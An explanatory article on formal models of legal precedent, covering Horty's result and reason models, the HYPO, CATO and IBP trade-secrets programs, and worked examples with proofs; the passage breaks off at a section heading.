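# Formal models of precedent and reasons as defaults, and their use for machine moral judgment

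## What does it mean for a past decision to bind a later one?

A precedent is a decided case that bears on later decisions. Precedent matters most in the common law, the legal tradition of England, the United States and many former British colonies, where much of the law grew out of judges' decisions in particular disputes. Bray (2025), in *The Concept of the Common Law*, names tort (the law of civil wrongs), contract, restitution and property among the fields that began this way. Statutes are simpler to apply. If a state's motor code requires registration for cars on public roads, a driver can read the rule and see that an unregistered car breaks it. Where there is no statute, someone has to work out what old judgments about other people require of her.

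Formal models of precedent are meant to let us calculate, from a collection of decided cases and the facts of a new one, whether the old cases settle the new case or leave the decision maker free. The philosopher John Horty (2025) has developed one of the most discussed of these models, the reason model, from legal theory and the field of AI and law, where researchers write programs that reason about cases. Horty thinks people also reason from precedent all the time outside the courts, so a good theory of precedent would also cover some ordinary practical reasoning.

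### Following, distinguishing, overruling

Under the common-law doctrine of stare decisis, Latin for standing by things decided, a later court has to apply an earlier decision even if its judges think their predecessors got the law wrong, because the earlier decision partly makes the law what it is. The legal philosopher Grant Lamond calls this practical authority in *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He distinguishes it from theoretical authority, which a decision has when there is reason to think it is probably right, for example because the judges were able, heard the evidence and had time to think. If a decision had only theoretical authority, a judge who found a mistake in its reasoning would have no cause to go on trusting it.

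Lamond argues that a doctrine of precedent doesn't have to make mistaken decisions binding. He is answering the argument that precedent would add nothing if courts only had to follow correct decisions, since they already have a duty to apply the law correctly. Some disputes, he replies, have no single correct answer in law, because the opposing arguments may be equally strong or nobody may be able to rank them. A court that decides such a dispute changes the law without making a mistake, and a legal system could make only those decisions binding. Common law judges must follow mistaken decisions too, though some courts have a limited power to undo them.

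Overruling a precedent removes its authority altogether, and a court's power to do this depends on its rank. A lower court cannot overrule a higher one. US federal trial judges, for example, must follow the court of appeals for their circuit, and the English Court of Appeal must follow the UK Supreme Court (before 2009, the House of Lords). Most appeal courts must also follow their own past decisions, but they can overrule them, usually only if they think them plainly wrong. Higher courts don't have to follow lower ones. If a court overlooks a binding decision from a higher court, lawyers say it decided *per incuriam*, through lack of care. Under the formal scheme in *When Precedents Clash* (2024), later courts may discard such a decision.

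Only part of what a judge writes has this binding force, and most cases produce no precedent, because the parties agree about the law and disagree about what happened. A precedent arises when the court has to settle a point of law. In an example from Lamond, a trustee, who holds property for someone else's benefit, wrongly gives it away, and the beneficiary sues the person who received it. Three facts favor returning the property: the recipient got trust property, the transfer breached the trust, and she paid nothing. Three others favor the recipient, since the trustee had good title, he had the legal power to transfer the property, and she acted in good faith, unaware of the breach. The court orders her to give the property back and bases its ruling on the first three facts. That ruling is the *ratio decidendi*, or ratio, and it is the part that later courts must take into account. The judge's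 other remarks are *obiter dicta* and bind no one.

Finding the ratio takes interpretation, because judges rarely label it and even an explicit formulation isn't binding word for word. Suppose someone drinks ginger beer from an opaque bottle, falls ill because there is a decomposing snail in it, and wins damages from the manufacturer although the two had no contract. The product could be described as a beverage, a consumable, an article for human use, or a thing that can injure people if its maker is careless. Depending on which description a later lawyer picks, the case governs anything from soft drinks to most manufactured goods. Formal models generally take that choice as given.

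Now suppose that a second person receives trust property as a gift and, before anyone complains, uses it as security for a loan. All three facts in the earlier ratio are present again, but the court may still let her keep the property because she relied on the gift to her detriment. This is called distinguishing the precedent, which means declining to follow it because of a relevant difference in the new case. The first decision keeps its authority, and the next recipient who has paid nothing and relied on nothing will lose. *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins 2026) describes a popular account on which later courts must either follow a binding precedent or distinguish it.

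Lamond points out a limit on this freedom. The second court cannot distinguish the first case by citing the recipient's good faith, because the first recipient also acted in good faith and lost anyway. Relying on that fact would imply that the first court weighed the reasons wrongly, and a court that can't overrule isn't entitled to act on that view. Still, every court has the power to distinguish, including the lowest. The Court of Appeal cannot overrule the Supreme Court, but it may distinguish a Supreme Court decision whose ratio fits the case in front of it.

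### Jack, Jo and the television

Horty sets the problem in a household. Jack and Jo have two children, Emma, who has just turned nine, and Max, who is twelve. The parents have agreed to respect each other's decisions about the children, in effect treating those decisions as precedents. One evening Emma asks Jo whether she can stay up and watch TV. She has done her chores and homework, but she didn't finish her dinner. Jo lets her, and gives as her reason that Emma is now nine.

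The next day Max asks Jack for the same thing. Max has also done his chores and left his dinner unfinished, but he hasn't done his homework, so Jack refuses. Max, who is well over nine, objects that since last night the house has had a rule that children of nine and over can stay up and watch TV.

What, if anything, binds Jack? He and Jo are like two judges of the same rank, and neither wants to reverse the decision about Emma's evening.

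On the strict rule view, defended by the legal theorists Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin, Max wins. Jo's decision created a rule, and the rule controls every case that fits its terms until someone with the authority to overrule it does so. This view gives precedent strong force, but it leaves no room for distinguishing, which common-law judges do routinely. It also binds Jack to wording that Jo chose while thinking about a girl who had finished her homework.

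On the standard model, which Horty regards as the most widespread position among legal theorists, a past decision sets a rule that later decision makers can adjust. Jack may narrow Jo's rule to say that children of nine and over can stay up unless they have failed to do their homework. The outcome of Emma's case stays the same, and Max goes to bed. Edward Levi, whose 1949 book on legal reasoning is a classic statement of this position, wrote that "the rules change as the rules are applied."

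The legal historian A. W. B. Simpson saw a paradox here in 1961. Courts are supposed to decide by rules so that their decisions will be consistent, but rules that change from case to case can't secure that consistency. If Jack can rewrite Jo's rule whenever he dislikes where it leads, her decision hardly constrains him. Defenders of the standard model, most prominently Joseph Raz, answer that Jack may change the rule only in certain ways, roughly by narrowing it without upsetting Emma's result. Those are real limits, but Horty raises a harder question. Jack will presumably change the rule only if he thinks he can improve it, and if he can, why should these particular limits stop him?

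Other theorists avoid the paradox by denying that precedent constrains through rules. On the result model, which Horty now calls the a fortiori model, Jo's stated reason doesn't matter. Jack must let a child stay up only if that child has every reason for staying up that Emma had and no further reason against it. Max's unfinished homework is a further reason against it, so Jack is free to refuse. If Max had done his homework, Jack would have had to say yes.

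The reason model, which Horty developed from a 2005 proposal by Lamond, gives weight to what Jo said without turning it into a rule. Jo let Emma stay up because she was nine, and so treated her age as a more important reason than the unfinished dinner. Jack has to respect that ranking, so he can't send Max to bed over the dinner. He can send Max to bed over the homework, because Jo never had to weigh homework against anything. Horty argued in an earlier paper, *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, that courts should be seen as doing the same on a larger scale, gradually building a shared priority ordering of reasons, whereas the older view has them making and amending rules.

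Another view, which Horty discusses as the natural model, is that past cases are only evidence, or at most ordinary facts to take into account. On this view, Jack should decide what is best for Max. Jack may learn from Emma's evening what Jo considers reasonable, and the evening may have raised Max's hopes. He can give these things whatever weight they seem to deserve, but Emma's decision does not otherwise bind him, and in Lamond's terms it has theoretical authority at most.

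This last view is a fair description of how people usually treat their own past choices, though Lamond and Horty differ on the point. Lamond writes that an individual who comes to doubt an earlier decision will normally reopen it, and that treating past decisions as binding regardless of their merits is a practice of institutions. Horty calls reasoning from precedent a familiar activity that everyone engages in. The household story doesn't quite settle the question, because Jo's decision binds Jack through an agreement between them. A father raising Max alone could change his mind overnight without wronging another decision maker, though Max might object that the change was unfair. The story is good evidence that precedent applies wherever several people have to decide by a common standard, but much weaker evidence that one person thinking through a moral question is bound in the same way.

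### The notation

Comparing these views exactly requires a common way to write cases down. Mullins, largely following Horty, gives the one now usually used, and the trust example is enough to illustrate it.

A factor is a fact that, when present, always favours the same side of a dispute. The fact that the recipient paid nothing is a factor for the beneficiary, and the recipient's good faith is a factor for the recipient. A fact situation, X, is the set of all factors present in a case, some for each side, so X has six members in the trust case. A reason, R, is a set of factors that all favour the same side. The outcome is s, and the opposite outcome is "not s". If s is returning the property, not s is keeping it.

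A case is then the triple (X, R, s): the fact situation, the stated reason, and the outcome. The stated reason is the formal counterpart of the ratio. Two conditions apply to it. Every factor in R must be present in X, since a court can't rest its decision on something that didn't happen, and all of them must favour s, the side that won. For the trust case this gives

- X = {received trust property, breach of trust, paid nothing, trustee had good title, trustee had power to transfer, good faith}
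- R = {received trust property, breach of trust, paid nothing}
- s = the recipient must return the property.

A case base is the set of decided cases against which a decision maker judges a new one. On the second evening, Jack's case base contains only Emma's case.

This translation leaves out the judge's argument for the ruling and everything said in passing. Factors are either present or absent, so the factor "at least nine years old" applies equally to Max at twelve and Emma at nine. The notation itself is neutral between the rival models. The result model uses X and s and ignores R, while the reason model relies heavily on R.

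A theory of precedent has to explain how past cases constrain a later decision maker while leaving that person room to respond to new circumstances. Treating past cases as strict rules easily explains the constraint but almost none of the flexibility, and treating them as mere evidence has the opposite problem. Builders of moral machines became interested in precedent because common-law courts accumulate a body of norms without anyone writing it all down in advance. Canavotto (2023), in *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, considers whether a robot childminder could acquire its norms in the same way.

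## How did legal reasoning programs come to describe cases by factors?

The practice of describing cases by factors comes from computer programs that American researchers built in the 1980s and 1990s to argue about trade secrets. The plaintiff in a trade secrets case has to show that her information was valuable, that she made reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and that the defendant either used it knowing it was confidential or got it by dubious means such as bribery. Defendants usually reply that the information was available from legitimate sources or that they worked it out themselves.

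Cases that lawyers treat as alike may have little in common on the surface, so a program that compared the raw facts would miss the similarity. Bench-Capon, in *HYPO'S Legacy*, a history of research on such programs, mentions a line of cases in which a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn all counted as relevantly similar to a car, because each was dangerous but didn't look it.

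### HYPO

Edwina Rissland and her doctoral student Kevin Ashley, at the University of Massachusetts, built HYPO to compare cases by 13 legally relevant aspects, which they called dimensions. Each dimension favours the plaintiff at one end and the defendant at the other. One is the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff has disclosed her secret. Ashley and Rissland (1987), in *Compare and Contrast*, explain that each dimension has conditions for when it applies, a fact that determines where a case lies on it, and a direction, which lets HYPO infer that each further outsider weakens the plaintiff's position.

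Given a new dispute, HYPO collects the stored cases that share at least one dimension with it and ranks them by inclusion. One precedent is closer to the dispute than another, or "more on point" as lawyers say, only if it shares every dimension the other shares and at least one more. In an example from Bench-Capon, one precedent shares three dimensions with the new case and another shares two, but neither outranks the other because the three do not include both of the two. The designers thus did not have to say how much each dimension matters.

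HYPO then cites a case for one side, answers for the other side, and rebuts the answer. Ashley and Rissland illustrate this with a dispute modelled on *Crown Industries v. Kawneer*. Crown had developed a hydraulic power pack for automatic doors. It sold the pack to five shops, told some outsiders about it, and later accused Kawneer of using its secrets in a competing product. HYPO's argument for Kawneer cites *Midland-Ross*, which the defendant won after the plaintiff had disclosed its secrets to outsiders. The answer for Crown is that the plaintiff in *Midland-Ross* had told 100 outsiders, while Crown told only a handful. It adds that the plaintiff in another case, *Data General*, won even though it had told 6,000. Kawneer's rebuttal is that the 6,000 had agreed to keep the secret and Crown's outsiders had not.

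HYPO can also alter the facts of a case to find changes that would help, and its name comes from these hypotheticals. If the outsiders in Crown's case had promised to keep quiet, *Data General* would become the closest precedent, and Crown would have a much better case. The court that decided the real dispute relied on *Midland-Ross*, as HYPO had in arguing for the defendant. The match is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the program argues as courts do, because it is only one example and the designers picked it themselves.

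HYPO produces arguments and doesn't decide which side should win. Ashley and Rissland held that in reasoning from cases "there seldom is one right answer", and that the program's output must always be read as a set of alternatives. They also had a practical reason to prefer arguments to statistics. HYPO had 33 cases, and Bench-Capon estimated that fitting a dividing line through a space of 13 dimensions would take hundreds or thousands.

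### CATO

Ashley moved to the University of Pittsburgh in 1989, where he and his student Vincent Aleven built CATO to teach law students how to distinguish cases. CATO replaced dimensions with 26 factors, 13 for each side, each of which was either present or absent in a case. An analyst read each of CATO's 148 cases and marked which factors were present, and the program represented the case only by that set of factors.

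Reducing dimensions to factors loses detail. CATO's factor "Secrets disclosed to outsiders" applies equally whether the plaintiff told five people or 100, so Crown's best answer to *Midland-Ross* can't be stated in CATO. Whoever draws up the factors also decides where a dimension stops favouring one side, which the parties could argue about in HYPO. Going by Bench-Capon's descriptions, though, the loss was limited, because ten of HYPO's 13 dimensions already had no more than two positions.

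The absence of a factor that favours one side normally doesn't favour the other. For example, it helps the plaintiff if the defendant bribed an employee, but it doesn't help the defendant if he bribed nobody. The one exception in CATO is security, where "security measures" favours the plaintiff and a separate factor, "no security measures", favours the defendant. Neither applies if the plaintiff took some care but not enough to count in her favour.

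Describing cases as sets of factors shows which differences an advocate can use. Suppose the plaintiff cites a precedent that a plaintiff won. The defendant can distinguish it by pointing to a factor that helped the earlier plaintiff and is missing now, or to a factor that helps the defendant now and was missing then. Any other difference makes the new plaintiff's case stronger than the old one, so raising it would hurt the defendant.

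Some of the usable differences matter more than others, so Aleven and Ashley arranged the factors in a hierarchy. The 26 factors are at the bottom, broader "abstract factors" are above them, and five issues, such as whether the information was valuable, are at the top. If the precedent involved deception and the new case involves bribery, for example, the plaintiff can play down the difference because both are questionable means of getting information. She can also argue that a factor on her side cancels one on the defendant's side if the two bear on the same broader question. If nothing nearby in the hierarchy makes up for the difference, the defendant can play it up.

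### An argument about Lynchburg Lemonade

*Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, decided in Alabama in 1987, concerned the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. *Utilizing Vector Space Models for Identifying Legal Factors from Text* (Falakmasir and Ashley, 2017) quotes the passages of the court's opinion that justify four of the case's factors. Mason told the recipe only to his bartenders, instructed them to tell nobody, and had the drink mixed out of the customers' sight (security measures). Apparently nobody else sold it (unique product). A witness named Randle agreed under cross-examination that he had thought the recipe was a secret formula (defendant knew the information was confidential). The fourth factor weighs against Mason, because another witness said he could copy the drink after tasting it (information could be reverse-engineered).

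Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, adds a fifth factor, that Mason had disclosed the information in negotiations, which also counts against him. Bench-Capon also lists factors for several other trade secrets cases, but warns that the analysis is his own and only for illustration. Two of these cases make useful precedents.

| Case | Winner | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant |
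|---|---|---|---|
| *Mason* | to be argued | security measures; unique product; defendant knew information was confidential | disclosure in negotiations; information could be reverse-engineered |
| *Laser Industries v. Eder* | plaintiff | security measures; defendant knew information was confidential; outsiders bound to secrecy; identical products | disclosure in negotiations; secrets disclosed to outsiders |
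| *Sandlin v. Johnson* | defendant | security measures | disclosure in negotiations; secrets disclosed to outsiders; information could be reverse-engineered |

Applied by hand, CATO's method produces the following argument. Mason's lawyer first cites *Laser*, which the plaintiff won. The two cases share three factors: the plaintiff disclosed information in negotiations, the plaintiff had taken security measures, and the defendant knew the information was confidential. No case on Bench-Capon's list that a plaintiff won shares more than three factors with *Mason*.

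The distillery's lawyer answers by distinguishing *Laser*. The plaintiff there had bound outsiders to secrecy and could show that the defendant's product was identical to his, and neither is true of Mason. Mason's recipe could also be worked out by tasting the drink, whereas nobody could reverse-engineer the information in *Laser*. The lawyer shouldn't mention that the plaintiff in *Laser* had told outsiders his secret, because he won in spite of it and Mason has no such weakness. She then cites *Sandlin* as a counterexample, because it also shares three factors with *Mason* and the defendant won.

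In rebuttal, Mason's lawyer distinguishes *Sandlin*, where the plaintiff had disclosed his secret to outsiders, his product was not unique, and the defendant did not know the information was confidential. She then plays down the differences from *Laser*. Binding outsiders to secrecy mattered in *Laser* because there were outsiders who knew the secret. Mason's drink was easy to copy, but nobody else sold it. Both facts bear on whether the recipe was valuable, so she can argue that they cancel out. She can't make that argument about the identical products in *Laser*, because no fact in Mason's favor bears on whether the distillery used his recipe. The distillery can press this point only if it denies using the recipe.

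Mason won. The court held that evidence that others could easily copy the drink had to be weighed together with the evidence that the recipe was a trade secret, and noted that earlier courts had protected information that was easy to duplicate. CATO's method produces the arguments on both sides, but a person still has to judge which of them succeed. Bench-Capon makes the same complaint about a later formal version of the scheme, which lists every possible rebuttal and leaves the reader to pick out the plausible ones.

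### Predicting the winner

Ashley and another student, Stefanie Brüninghaus, then used this kind of argument to predict the outcomes of cases. Their program, Issue-Based Prediction (IBP), arranges CATO's five issues in a structure taken from the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. The plaintiff must show that the information was valuable, that she kept it secret, and that the defendant either obtained it by improper means or used it in breach of a confidential relationship. IBP uses the factors and the stored cases to determine which side each issue favours, then combines the results into a prediction.

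IBP also treats some factors as stronger than others. A "knock-out" factor, such as deception, raises its side's chance of winning by at least 80 percent over the baseline. A weak factor raises it by less than 20 percent, and IBP ignores an issue if only weak factors bear on it. IBP classes both of the distillery's factors in *Mason* as weak.

Brüninghaus and Ashley tested IBP against versions of HYPO and CATO adapted for prediction and against several machine-learning methods. They report that IBP was more accurate than all of them, by statistically significant margins, and that the structure of issues and the cases both contributed to its accuracy. Bench-Capon's history gives its accuracy as 91.8 percent on 184 cases, 148 of them CATO's and 36 new, though a table in the same history gives 91.4 percent on 186 cases. The most accurate of the other programs, which learns rules from examples,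 reached 88 percent.

HYPO predicted only 68 percent of cases correctly, mostly because it gave no answer in 50 of them. When it did answer, it was right 93 percent of the time, slightly more often than IBP. IBP did better overall because it abstained only once.

These figures are a poorer guide to new lawsuits than they seem. The factors came from people who had read the court's opinion, which a judge writes after deciding who wins. When Brüninghaus and Ashley had another program, SMILE, find the factors in written summaries of the cases, accuracy fell to closer to 70 percent. Falakmasir and Ashley later trained classifiers to find factors in full opinions, and the best ones found only about half of the factors legal experts had marked. They also note that their test opinions, largely from the collections behind HYPO, CATO and IBP, were carefully selected rather than randomly sampled. Other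 researchers have had trouble checking or extending the results because most of the case analyses aren't available to them. Later programs have scored above 90 percent, one getting 31 of 32 cases right, but only on the small subset of cases that researchers could obtain.

### From arguments to preferences

HYPO and CATO supply arguments for both sides of a case, and IBP predicts how a court will decide it. None of them was meant to tell a judge what she must do. A judge can know that plaintiffs like this one usually win without knowing whether she is obliged to find for this one. All three programs also start from a list of relevant considerations that experts drew from existing law, and they were not built to discover what matters in a dispute or to assess whether the old decisions were right.

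Ashley and Rissland did describe past decisions in a way that could be turned into a test of obligation. A court that decides a case, they wrote in 1987, ranks the features that favour its decision above those that count against it. In 1998 Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor expressed this in logic, in a paper on modelling precedent as a formal dialogue game. As Bench-Capon explains it, they rewrite each case as two rules and a priority between them. For *Mason* these are:

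- r1: {security measures, unique product, defendant knew information was confidential} → Mason wins
- r2: {disclosure in negotiations, information could be reverse-engineered} → the distillery wins
- r1 takes priority over r2, because Mason won.

Each rule contains every factor its side had. Prakken and Sartor assume that an additional factor always strengthens the side it favours, so the priority also covers some cases no court has heard. If a later plaintiff has at least Mason's three factors, and the defendant has none beyond the distillery's two, the plaintiff's case is at least as strong as Mason's, so she should win too.

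One decision settles only a small share of the possible conflicts in this way. With 13 factors on each side, there are 2^13, or 8,192, possible sets of factors for the plaintiff and as many for the defendant, which makes about 67 million pairs to rank. *Mason* settles 1,024 × 4 = 4,096 of them, roughly one in 16,000. Bench-Capon concludes that there will probably never be enough decided cases to rank every pair.

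Prakken and Sartor addressed this by letting an arguer "broaden" a rule, leaving out some of the winner's factors while keeping the rule's priority. Each factor left out doubles the number of pairs the case settles. If two of Mason's factors would have been enough without the unique product, the decision covers 8,192 pairs. But the arguer has no authority for this claim unless a court has agreed. Sometimes there is evidence in the opinion. Bench-Capon notes that when the Alabama court dealt with the claim that the drink was easy to copy, it didn't mention that the product was unique. He infers that the security measures alone outweighed the ease of copying.

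Horty's reason model builds this kind of selection into the account of precedent by using the court's stated reason in the winner's rule instead of everything that favoured the winner. The test for whether past cases bind is the same with either kind of rule. A court must decide for one side if deciding for the other would make the case base inconsistent, that is, if it would rank the same two reasons in opposite ways. Bench-Capon cautions that real courts may not respect this formal constraint. Where neither outcome would cause an inconsistency, the court is free to decide either way, and the lawyers have to go back to citing and distinguishing cases as they do in HYPO and CATO.

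## When does a past case force the outcome of a new one?

The priority that Prakken and Sartor derive from *Mason* helps a later plaintiff only if she has at least the three factors Mason had. Horty has developed two models of when precedents bind, and only the first, the result model, keeps this limit. He took its name from Larry Alexander and worked it out in a 2004 paper. The reason model, which he based on Lamond's proposal, followed in 2011. In *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, Horty and Bench-Capon (2012) connected the reason model to HYPO, CATO and their successors. One of their aims was to explain how a court can draw conclusions from precedents when the new case isn't at least as strong as an old one in every respect.

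Both models use the notation (X, R, s) for a decided case. The fact situation of the new dispute is Y, which has at least one factor on each side, since otherwise there would be nothing to weigh. This section uses the basic version, in which each case has exactly one stated reason. Judges sometimes give several, and Adam Rigoni has adapted the reason model to allow for that.

### The result model

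On the result model, the precedents force outcome s in Y if the case base contains some case (X, R, s) that meets two conditions:

- Y contains every factor for s that X contains.
- X contains every factor against s that Y contains.

A past case decided for outcome s forces s in a new case when the side asking for s has every factor in its favor that the earlier winner had, and no factors against it that the earlier winner didn't face. Lawyers call this reasoning a fortiori, "with stronger reason". If no past case meets both conditions for either outcome, the court is free to decide either way.

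Prakken's *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* illustrates the model with six factors from trade secrets law, two precedents and a new dispute.

| Case | Winner | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First precedent | plaintiff | deception; security measures | obtainable elsewhere; disclosed to outsiders |
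| Second precedent | defendant | bribery | obtainable elsewhere; disclosed to outsiders |
| New dispute | to be decided | bribery; security measures | reverse-engineerable; disclosed to outsiders |

The plaintiff cites the first precedent, but it doesn't force a decision for her. The defendant in that case had deceived the plaintiff, and this one hasn't. Her product can also be reverse-engineered, and the first plaintiff's could not. The defendant cites the second precedent, but it doesn't force a decision for the defendant either. In that case the information was available elsewhere and the plaintiff had taken no security measures, and neither is true here. The court may therefore decide either way.

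Under the result model, the court is free to decide most disputes either way, as it is here. With three factors for each side, there are 7 × 7 = 49 possible fact situations in which each side has at least one factor in its favor. The first precedent forces the outcome in six of them and the second in two, which leaves the court free in the other 41.

### The reason model

The reason model also takes account of R. A court that rests its decision on R treats R as enough to outweigh everything on the losing side taken together. If R outweighs all of that, it outweighs any part of it too, and any larger reason that includes R should be at least as strong as R. Each case therefore yields rankings between reasons on opposite sides. Let U be any reason against s and V any reason for s. The case (X, R, s) ranks U below V, written U < V, if

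- X contains every factor in U, and
- V contains every factor in R.

Suppose the court in Prakken's first precedent found for the plaintiff because the defendant had deceived her, and said nothing about her security measures. Its decision ranks the defence factors {disclosed to outsiders} and {obtainable elsewhere}, separately and combined, below {deception}. They also rank below {deception, bribery}, because that reason includes deception. The decision doesn't rank disclosure against security measures, because the court didn't rely on the measures.

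The step from R to larger reasons relies on Prakken and Sartor's assumption about additional factors. In an earlier paper, Prakken gave a counterexample about jogging, where hot and wet weather together may affect the decision differently from either alone. Horty and Bench-Capon answer that such a case has three factors, hot, wet and hot-and-wet, and that the assumption holds once the analyst lists all three. This preserves the assumption, but the analyst has to notice which combinations behave oddly. Horty and Bench-Capon also warn against counting factors, because one factor can outweigh several and the number of factors in a case depends partly on how finely the analyst divided up the facts.

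Four definitions complete the model:

1. The priority ordering of a case base contains U < V if at least one of its cases ranks U below V.
2. A case base is inconsistent if, for some pair of reasons U and V, its ordering contains both U < V and V < U. Otherwise it is consistent.
3. Given a consistent case base, a court may decide Y for s on the basis of a reason R if adding the case (Y, R, s) keeps the case base consistent.
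4. The case base requires outcome s in Y if there is no reason in Y on which a court may decide for not s.

The third definition applies to an outcome together with a reason, so a court may be free to reach an outcome, but only for some of the available reasons. The result model has no such restriction.

### Two short tests

Applying these definitions directly would be slow. A list as long as CATO's, with 13 factors on each side, gives roughly 67 million pairs of opposing reasons, as counted earlier. Showing that an outcome is required would also mean trying every reason the other side could give. Two tests make this unnecessary.

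Two decisions with opposite outcomes, (X, R, s) and (Y, S, not s), conflict exactly when each court's stated reason was also present in the other court's case, that is, when Y contains all of R and X contains all of S.

To prove it, suppose first that the condition holds. The first court had S in front of it and based its decision on R, so its case ranks S below R. The second court had R in front of it and based its decision on S, so its case ranks R below S, which contradicts the first ranking.

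Suppose the two cases rank some pair of reasons in opposite ways, with U < V in the first and V < U in the second. By the definition of the ranking, U < V in the first case means that U lies in X and R lies in V, and V < U in the second means that V lies in Y and S lies in U. So R lies in Y and S lies in X, which is the condition of the test.

A consistent case base forces outcome s in a new situation Y exactly when it contains a case (X, R, s) where every factor in R is also in Y, and every factor against s that is in Y is also in X.

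The proof uses the conflict test. If such a case exists, any reason S that a court could give for not s consists of factors against s in Y, all of which are also in X. R is in Y, so each stated reason is present in the other case, and the two decisions conflict whichever S the court picks. If no such case exists, the court can decide for not s by citing every factor against s in Y. Each precedent for s then either has a stated reason that is absent from Y or lacks at least one of the cited factors, so none conflicts with the new decision.

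The second half of this proof also shows how a court can check whether it may depart from the precedents. The court need only consider the largest reason available to it, because if that reason is not allowed, no smaller one is.

Prakken proves a version of the forcing test in which a precedent forces its outcome if it has no relevant differences from the new case. Relevant differences are those an advocate can use to distinguish a precedent in CATO, except that a missing factor matters only if it belonged to the precedent's stated reason.

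In Prakken's example, if the first court relied on deception alone, its case forces a decision for every plaintiff whom the defendant deceived, provided the defendant can cite nothing beyond availability elsewhere and disclosure to outsiders. A deceived plaintiff who took no security measures must therefore win, though under the result model the court was free to decide against her. If the second court relied on both of the defendant's factors, its case forces no more than it does under the result model, and the two precedents together settle 14 of the 49 fact situations instead of eight.

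The forcing test requires one comparison of sets per precedent. With CATO's 148 cases and 26 factors, finding out whether the case base forces either outcome would take at most 148 × 26 = 3,848 yes-or-no checks, and a person could do them by hand in a day or so. The test also shows which precedent forces the outcome or, if none does, exactly how each precedent differs from the new dispute. Checking the whole case base for consistency means applying the conflict test to each pair of opposite decisions, and 148 cases contain at most 5,476 such pairs.

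A consistent case base never forces both outcomes in a new case, so a later court always has at least one outcome it may reach. Suppose (X, R, s) forces s in Y and (Z, S, not s) forces not s in Y. Then R is among the factors for s in Y, all of which are in Z, and S is among the factors against s in Y, all of which are in X. By the conflict test, the two precedents already conflicted before the new dispute arose. When past decisions do conflict, the tests no longer work as stated, and the model needs repair.

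Where neither outcome is required, ranking precedents by how little they differ from the new dispute, much as HYPO ranks them by shared dimensions, can't settle a contest between precedents for opposite sides. Prakken proves that if each has some relevant difference from the new dispute, the two lists of differences have no factor in common, so neither contains the other. A precedent differs when the side that won it now lacks a factor it had then, or the other side has gained one. In the example, the first precedent differs by deception and reverse engineering, and the second by security measures and availability elsewhere. To prefer one of them, the court has to judge how much those facts matter.

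### Emma's evening in symbols

In the household example, two facts favour letting a child stay up to watch TV: the child is nine or older, and the chores are done. Unfinished dinner and unfinished homework count against it. As is usual in CATO, the absence of a factor for one side doesn't help the other, so neglected chores don't count against staying up and finished homework doesn't count in favour. These are stipulations, and the results below would change if we treated the absence of a good fact as a bad one, which a later section discusses.

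Jo's decision about Emma becomes:

- X = {nine or older, chores done, dinner unfinished}
- R = {nine or older}
- s = the child may stay up

It gives {dinner unfinished} < {nine or older} and {dinner unfinished} < {nine or older, chores done}. It does not rank the unfinished dinner against the chores alone, because Jo didn't say the chores would have been enough.

Suppose Jack has to decide about several children, and Emma's is the only past case each time. Sam is a ten-year-old cousin and Lucy is a seven-year-old cousin.

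| Child | For | Against | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | nine or older; chores done | dinner unfinished; homework unfinished | Jack is free | Jack is free, but a refusal must cite the homework |
| Max, if he had done his homework | nine or older; chores done | dinner unfinished | Max must stay up | Max must stay up |
| Sam | nine or older | dinner unfinished | Jack is free | Sam must stay up |
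| Lucy | chores done | dinner unfinished | Jack is free | Jack is free |

("Must stay up" here means that Jack has to allow it.)

Jack cannot refuse Max only because he didn't finish his dinner. That reason was also true of Emma, and Jo's reason, that the child is at least nine, is true of Max, so the two decisions would conflict. Jack can refuse because Max didn't finish his homework, since that was not true of Emma. He can also cite the dinner and the homework together.

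The two models give different outcomes for Sam, who neglected his chores and didn't finish his dinner. On the result model, Emma's case doesn't settle his, because she had done her chores and that may have helped her, so Jack can send Sam to bed. On the reason model, Jo has already decided that being nine is enough to outweigh an unfinished dinner. Since his dinner is the only reason to send Sam to bed, Jack has to let him stay up.

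Lucy's case is open on both models. She isn't nine, so Jo's stated reason doesn't apply to her, and Jack can refuse without distinguishing Emma's case. He can also say yes, since he and Jo have never refused anyone.

### The result model as a special case

Both models would have given the same outcome for Sam's evening if Jo had said that Emma could stay up because she was nine and had done her chores. More generally, suppose every court cites all the factors on the winning side, so that R contains every factor for s in X. The first condition of the forcing test, that Y contains all of R, then requires Y to contain every factor for s in X, which is the first condition of the result model. The second condition is the same in both models. So when the case base is consistent, the two models force the same outcomes. Prakken credits Horty with the proof.

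The two notions of consistency also coincide. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) defines a case base as consistent on the result model if no case in it violates the a fortiori constraint. For example, a case violates the constraint if the defendant won although the plaintiff had more in her favour, and less against her, than a plaintiff who won another case in the base. The conflict test gives the same condition when the stated reasons are as wide as possible.

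Since R is never larger than the set of all factors for the winner, the first condition of the forcing test is never harder to meet on the reason model than on the result model. So precedents that are consistent on both models force every outcome on the reason model that they force on the result model. Prakken's precedents settle eight fact situations on the result model, all of which are among the 14 they settle on the reason model.

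Conversely, Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, turn any reason-model precedent into a result-model one by removing some of its facts. They keep the stated reason and all the factors favoring the losing side, and drop the winner's other factors. Emma's case then becomes one in which Jo let an imaginary nine-year-old stay up who had left her dinner and done no chores. Sam's facts are exactly the same, so he must be allowed to stay up too.

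With this translation, Liu and colleagues can describe consistency without mentioning rankings of reasons. Suppose a policy assigns every possible fact situation to the plaintiff, the defendant, or neither, and never changes the winner when we add a factor on the winner's side or remove one on the loser's. They prove that a case base is consistent if and only if some policy of this kind agrees with all its trimmed precedents. Jo and Jack have therefore been consistent if and only if one parent following such a policy could have made all their decisions.

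### Every decision adds to the ordering

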